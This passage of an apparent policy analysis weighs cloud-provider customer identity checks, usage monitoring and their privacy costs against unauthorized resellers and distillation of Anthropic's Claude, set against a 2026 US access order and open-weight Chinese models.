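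In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and future releases, according to the 26 June letter. OpenAI announced the same day that, at the government's request, it would first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI may have agreed for its own security reasons, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight.

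### What customer checks could achieve

If cloud providers had to verify every customer's identity and owners, unauthorized resellers would find it much harder to open thousands of accounts, because each account would need a real company or a convincing forgery. All the large providers would have to take part, because a reseller turned away by one could move to another. A government rule would secure their participation more reliably than a developer's terms, because without a rule, a provider that checks carefully would lose customers to one that doesn't.

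Identity checks are less useful once a customer has an account. Some resellers use login credentials stolen from legitimate companies that would have passed any check. Others may be real businesses that conceal whom they serve. Anthropic found one reseller account that relayed tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One customer was drafting a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory, and a check on the account holder would not have revealed this. To catch such cases, a cloud provider has to monitor the account's activity and sometimes read prompts, which requires the kind of data storage that many Bedrock customers disliked.

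Checking customers is also expensive. A passport or company registration may be enough to identify a customer, but tracing indirect owners can mean working through several holding companies in different countries. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described data centres and their customers as already on the "front lines" of national security law. Amazon can afford a compliance department more easily than a small cloud company, so strict rules might strengthen the large providers' position.

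Checking only heavy users would cost less than checking everyone. A student who sends 50 prompts a week can't copy much of a model, but an account that sends 50,000 a day might. Resellers would split their traffic among smaller accounts, as they already do, so providers would also have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details. This approach would work best against distillation, since copying on the scale Anthropic described takes millions of exchanges. It would do less to stop a spy or criminal who needs only a few good answers.

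Checking identities invades privacy less than reading prompts. Amazon would learn who owns a law firm but not what its lawyers ask Claude. Thieves would still want the records, and US authorities could demand them, which would worry some foreign customers. Unauthorized resellers are a privacy risk too. Anthropic reported that they often save their users' conversations without permission and that Chinese developers buy the conversations to train models. Some of the data Anthropic found came from users of model-routing services popular in the United States and Europe. This data included names, email addresses and company information.

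Better identification would also make government orders more precise. If Anthropic and the cloud providers had known which users were foreign, the June order would have left Americans with access. But that precision would make it politically easier to exclude foreigners. An order that cuts off American banks and hospitals soon meets opposition at home, so one that affects only foreigners could last much longer. Allied countries were already worried in June because they had lost tools for defending their networks.

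Open-weight models limit what any of these checks can achieve. A Chinese company that can't buy Claude can download Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi without facing an ownership test. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, so some of Claude's abilities may already be available in models anyone can run. Anthropic adds that its safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from Claude.

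This makes it more important to stop large-scale copying than to exclude every Chinese-owned customer. If a retailer in Shanghai must use Qwen instead of Claude, it loses some quality and the United States gains very little security. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. By contrast, a check that delays a competing developer collecting millions of answers may also delay the open-weight model that everyone else would download.
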